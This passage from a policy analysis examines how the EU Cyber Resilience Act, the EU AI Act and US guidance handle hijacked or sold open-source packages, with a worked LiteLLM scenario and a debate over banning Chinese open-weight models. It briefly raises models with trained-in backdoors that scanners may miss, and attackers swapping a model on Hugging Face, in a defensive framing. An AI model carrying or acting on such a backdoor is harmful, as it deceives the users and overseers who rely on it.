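The date when stewards must start reporting is less clear. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes their duty alongside the manufacturers' without giving a separate date. ENISA's web page *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says stewards are expected to use the system "once applicable". The web page seems closer to the law, because the article that sets out stewards' duties takes effect in December 2027.

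OpenSSF warned in June that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the Act's compliance deadline and unready for it (Muncaster, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*). Some businesses want lighter rules, and a German press release in November called for a slimmer Act to relieve mid-sized firms (*Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) verschlanken / Mittelständische Unternehmen entlasten*, 2026). The EU is also considering a single entry point for the incident reports that several of its laws require (European Parliament, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*).

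### A company that ships a hijacked package

Suppose a company sells EU customers a desktop program that answers questions about documents. On October 21, 2026, it sends them an update containing the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0, and discovers this at 13:00 UTC. The Act treats an incident as severe if it could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a customer's systems. The company therefore has to report the incident even if it doesn't yet know whether the malware ran.

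| Latest time | What the company must send |
|---|---|
| October 22, 13:00 UTC | An early warning, including whether it suspects a crime and in which EU countries it has supplied the product |
| October 24, 13:00 UTC | A first assessment, with the steps it has taken and the steps customers can take |
| One month after the second report | A full description, the likely cause and the remedies |

The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and ENISA at the same time. The company must also tell affected customers and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. Warning customers is the most urgent step, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for it. The LiteLLM attacker was trying stolen credentials within hours, so a company could meet every official deadline and still warn its customers too late.

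From December 2027 the company will also have to exercise "due diligence" when it chooses components. The Act's introduction suggests four checks, of which a company might need only some:

- whether the component carries a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU rules
- whether it receives regular security updates
- whether public databases list any known vulnerabilities in it
- whether it passes additional security tests

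These checks are better at finding neglected software than hijacked software. LiteLLM published updates often, and no database could have listed the malicious release in its first minutes. A CE mark would have described the company's normal product and processes, which the attacker had subverted. Only the security tests had a reasonable chance of catching the malware. The list does not mention pinning, waiting periods or checking who can publish a package.

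However, the Act requires a company to take enough care that components don't compromise its product, so completing the four checks may not be a sufficient defense. A regulator could reasonably ask why the company shipped a release that was only hours old. Nobody will know how strict regulators are until they start deciding cases.

The Act also requires a bill of materials, but the list only has to cover the product's top-level dependencies. If the product used a library that depended on LiteLLM, the company could legally leave LiteLLM off the list. Companies that want the list to help them during an attack will have to include indirect dependencies too.

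The Act defines software as "computer code", but a trained model's weights file is mostly numbers, so it is debatable whether the weights count as a component that needs its own due diligence. A company that builds a model into its program still has to make the whole program secure.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective software even if they were not careless, and excludes free software supplied outside a commercial activity. But only individuals can claim under it. Most of the known victims of the 2026 hijacks were companies whose keys were stolen, and they would have to rely on their contracts or national law.

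### A volunteer who sells a project

If a stranger offers a volunteer $20,000 for a popular Python package that has never made any money, the Act does not require the volunteer to investigate the buyer, tell users or notify an authority. The Act does not directly address whether selling the project is a commercial supply of the software. It probably is not, since the buyer is paying for control of the project and users still get the package free.

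A buyer who starts charging for the package, or uses it to sell something else, becomes a manufacturer under the Act, while one who claims to be another hobbyist has no duties. Someone who plans to plant a backdoor is already planning a crime, so they are unlikely to comply with the 24-hour deadline for reporting the incident.

The sellers of Essential Plugin would have been in a different position because their plugins made money. Had the Act fully applied in 2025, they would probably have been manufacturers for any sales in the EU. Several of its rules come close to covering such a sale:

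- **Closing down.** A manufacturer that ceases operations and can no longer comply must tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. Essential Plugin continued to operate under its buyer.
- **Contact details.** A manufacturer must give its name and address with the product. An honest buyer would have to change them, but users would have to notice the change themselves.
- **Records.** Businesses must be able to tell the authorities, on request, who supplied them with a product. This could help an investigation after an attack.
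- **Substantial modification.** Someone who changes a product in a way that affects its security can take on a manufacturer's duties. A new owner does not change the product by taking it over, so this rule would apply only once they altered the code.

The Act does not require anyone to tell users that a different person can now publish updates. This is its most important gap for hijacked and sold projects, and it would be difficult to close by regulating volunteers, who may live anywhere and have no lawyer. It would be better to regulate package registries, which already record who can publish each package. A law could require the largest registries to publish notices of ownership changes, which would add no duties for volunteers.

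Stewards could do something similar without a new law. The Act requires each steward to have a security policy but leaves much of the policy's content open. A foundation could require that two existing maintainers agree and users be notified before a project gains a new publisher.

### The EU AI Act's rule for suppliers

The EU AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 25, the company that provides such a system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI system, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the law.

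The rule exempts suppliers who make tools or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. A recruitment company that pays for a document-scanning service to use in its system would need an agreement with that supplier, but not with the maintainers of a free Python package, even if the system could not run without the package.

The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. Read literally, the rule could therefore require a written agreement for a model that anyone can download. A developer would probably struggle to negotiate agreements with thousands of strangers, though standard terms published with the model might be enough.

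The agreement does not have to mention changes of ownership, but the provider could ask for a clause requiring notice before a sale. This would be useful with small AI suppliers, which larger companies often buy. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

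### What the US government asks for

In 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain a signed statement from each of their software suppliers declaring that it followed secure development practices. This "attestation" is unrelated to the provenance attestations on PyPI and npm. The practices listed in the standard form, published in 2024, included keeping track of where third-party components came from. Agencies did not need a form for open-source software that they downloaded for free.

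The budget office withdrew the requirement in January 2026 and left each agency to decide what assurance it needs, though agencies may still use the form. The change spares suppliers some paperwork, and a signature would not have stopped any of the hijacks of 2026. But the form gave a senior person at each supplier a reason to ask how the company checked its components. Whether they still have that reason depends on the agency.

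The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published more specific advice for AI. Its voluntary 2024 profile for generative AI, SP 800-218A, adds AI-related tasks to NIST's general guide to secure development. It advises developers to check the integrity, origin and security of any third-party model, dataset or adapter before using it. A company that followed this advice would have a good chance of noticing that someone had replaced a Hugging Face model.

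US federal guidance on bills of materials is also voluntary. In August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a draft update of what these lists should contain, adding a hash for each component. The draft covered software in general, and a list for AI would also need to include models, datasets and adapters.

### A proposed ban based on a model's origin

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed barring AI models developed in China from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The proposal concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It is one of the chairs' 12 recommendations and is not law. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists others, including an AI bill of materials, a standard for where models come from, systematic testing of Chinese models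 and a programme to build American ones.

The report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China bases much of its case on the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about their equipment in 2012, but carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs expect AI models to be even harder to remove, since a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products.

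They also argue that the developers increasingly answer to the Chinese government, and that ordinary tests may not detect differences in how their models behave. This is a serious concern because a developer could train a backdoor into the first version of a model. Pinning would not help in that case, and file scanners would probably miss the backdoor. For a system that controls a power station, it may be sensible to refuse a model on suspicion alone.

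Mark Montgomery, a security expert quoted by Smalley, expects companies and utilities to ignore security to get a lower initial cost. If he is right, advice alone would change little.

There are also good arguments against the ban, and the first comes from the chairs' own evidence. If people can rename a Chinese model and build it into other products, a contractor may not know it is using one. Honest contractors would spend money tracing their models, while careless ones could sign a declaration without checking. The ban could not work well until the proposed bill of materials and sourcing standard existed.

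The report also finds that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that can compete on price and performance. Until that changes, contractors would have to pay more or accept weaker models. In the House Select Committee on China's announcement of the findings, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees ask whether US policy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

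The comparison with Huawei is also imperfect. A company that has its own copy of a model can keep running it even if the developer stops releasing new models, and the developer can't change that copy remotely. Dependence is a greater danger for companies that expect to keep upgrading. The chairs note that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

Some of the dangers they describe would remain after a ban. They cite break-ins at South Korean banks in which an attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Barring American contractors from using DeepSeek would not stop criminals from using it.

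Checking the country of origin would also have given no warning of the 2026 hijacks, because the attackers chose popular software that companies had no reason to avoid. If an attacker took over the name of an American model on Hugging Face, the replacement could pass a rule based only on where the model was developed.

A narrow ban for the most sensitive systems therefore seems defensible, but a ban covering all federal contract work would be premature. Reliable records of where models come from would help against both hostile developers and hijackers, so Congress could reasonably start there.

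Congress has considered other approaches. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2025, would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to foreign adversaries unless they first obtained approval, according to MeriTalk. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

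### Liability or payment

The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act both exempt volunteers and place obligations on the companies that profit from their code. The best argument for this is that these companies choose what to install and have the money to check it. They can also set a waiting period for updates, test them or stop using a package, and the threat of a fine gives them a reason to do so.

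The best argument for paying maintainers is that their work protects everyone who uses a package. If a hundred companies each review the same package, they may repeat each other's work and keep the results to themselves. The same money could pay a second maintainer to review changes and approve releases. It could also make a tired volunteer less likely to hand the project to the first person who offers help.

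The available sums are small compared with the amount of software:

- Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body, had invested more than €23 million in about 60 open-source technologies by late 2024.
- In March 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies gave $12.5 million for open-source security through the Linux Foundation.
- Anthropic separately promised $1.5 million over two years to the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI.
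- GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives each project $10,000, along with security training.

The 48 AI projects in Cesarano and Monperrus's reference set relied on 11,508 packages. If the $12.5 million were split evenly among only those packages, each would receive a one-time payment of about $1,090. Funders therefore have to choose among packages, and they may overlook a small one that an attacker notices first.

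There is some evidence that paying maintainers improves security. GitHub reported that the first 71 projects in its fund fixed more than 1,100 vulnerabilities that its scanner had found. The grants, at $10,000 each, totaled $710,000, or roughly $650 per fix, before the cost of the training. But some of the flaws may have been minor, and the projects might have fixed some anyway. In Tidelift's 2024 survey, paid maintainers were 55% more likely to follow important security and maintenance practices. But well-run projects may also find it easier to attract money, and Tidelift has an interest in this finding because its business is paying maintainers.

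Nobody seems to have measured whether paying maintainers prevents hijacks or hostile sales. LiteLLM had a company behind it and was hijacked twice in seven months. Essential Plugin made a profit, and its owner still sold it to the highest bidder. Payment would probably have helped more with XZ Utils, whose one unpaid maintainer could not keep up, although a fund might well have paid the attacker, Jia Tan, too.

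Liability also has drawbacks. Companies may send unpaid maintainers long questionnaires to show diligence, even though the law does not oblige anyone to answer. Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over many customers, while a five-person company may have to postpone other work. Some companies may decide that a closed product from a large supplier is easier to defend to a regulator, whether or not it is safer.

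The two approaches work better together. The Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers to report flaws they find in a component to its maintainer and share any fix they have written. It also lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes, which users and manufacturers could pay for, to assess open-source software against the Act's requirements. If many companies need to show that the same package is safe, they have a reason to share the cost of assessing it.

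Funders could also attach conditions that the law does not impose. A company that pays for a package could ask for a second person to approve each release and for 30 days' notice before anyone new gains the right to publish. The maintainer could refuse the money. These conditions would not bind unfunded projects, but the notice period could give users of funded ones time to react to a sale.
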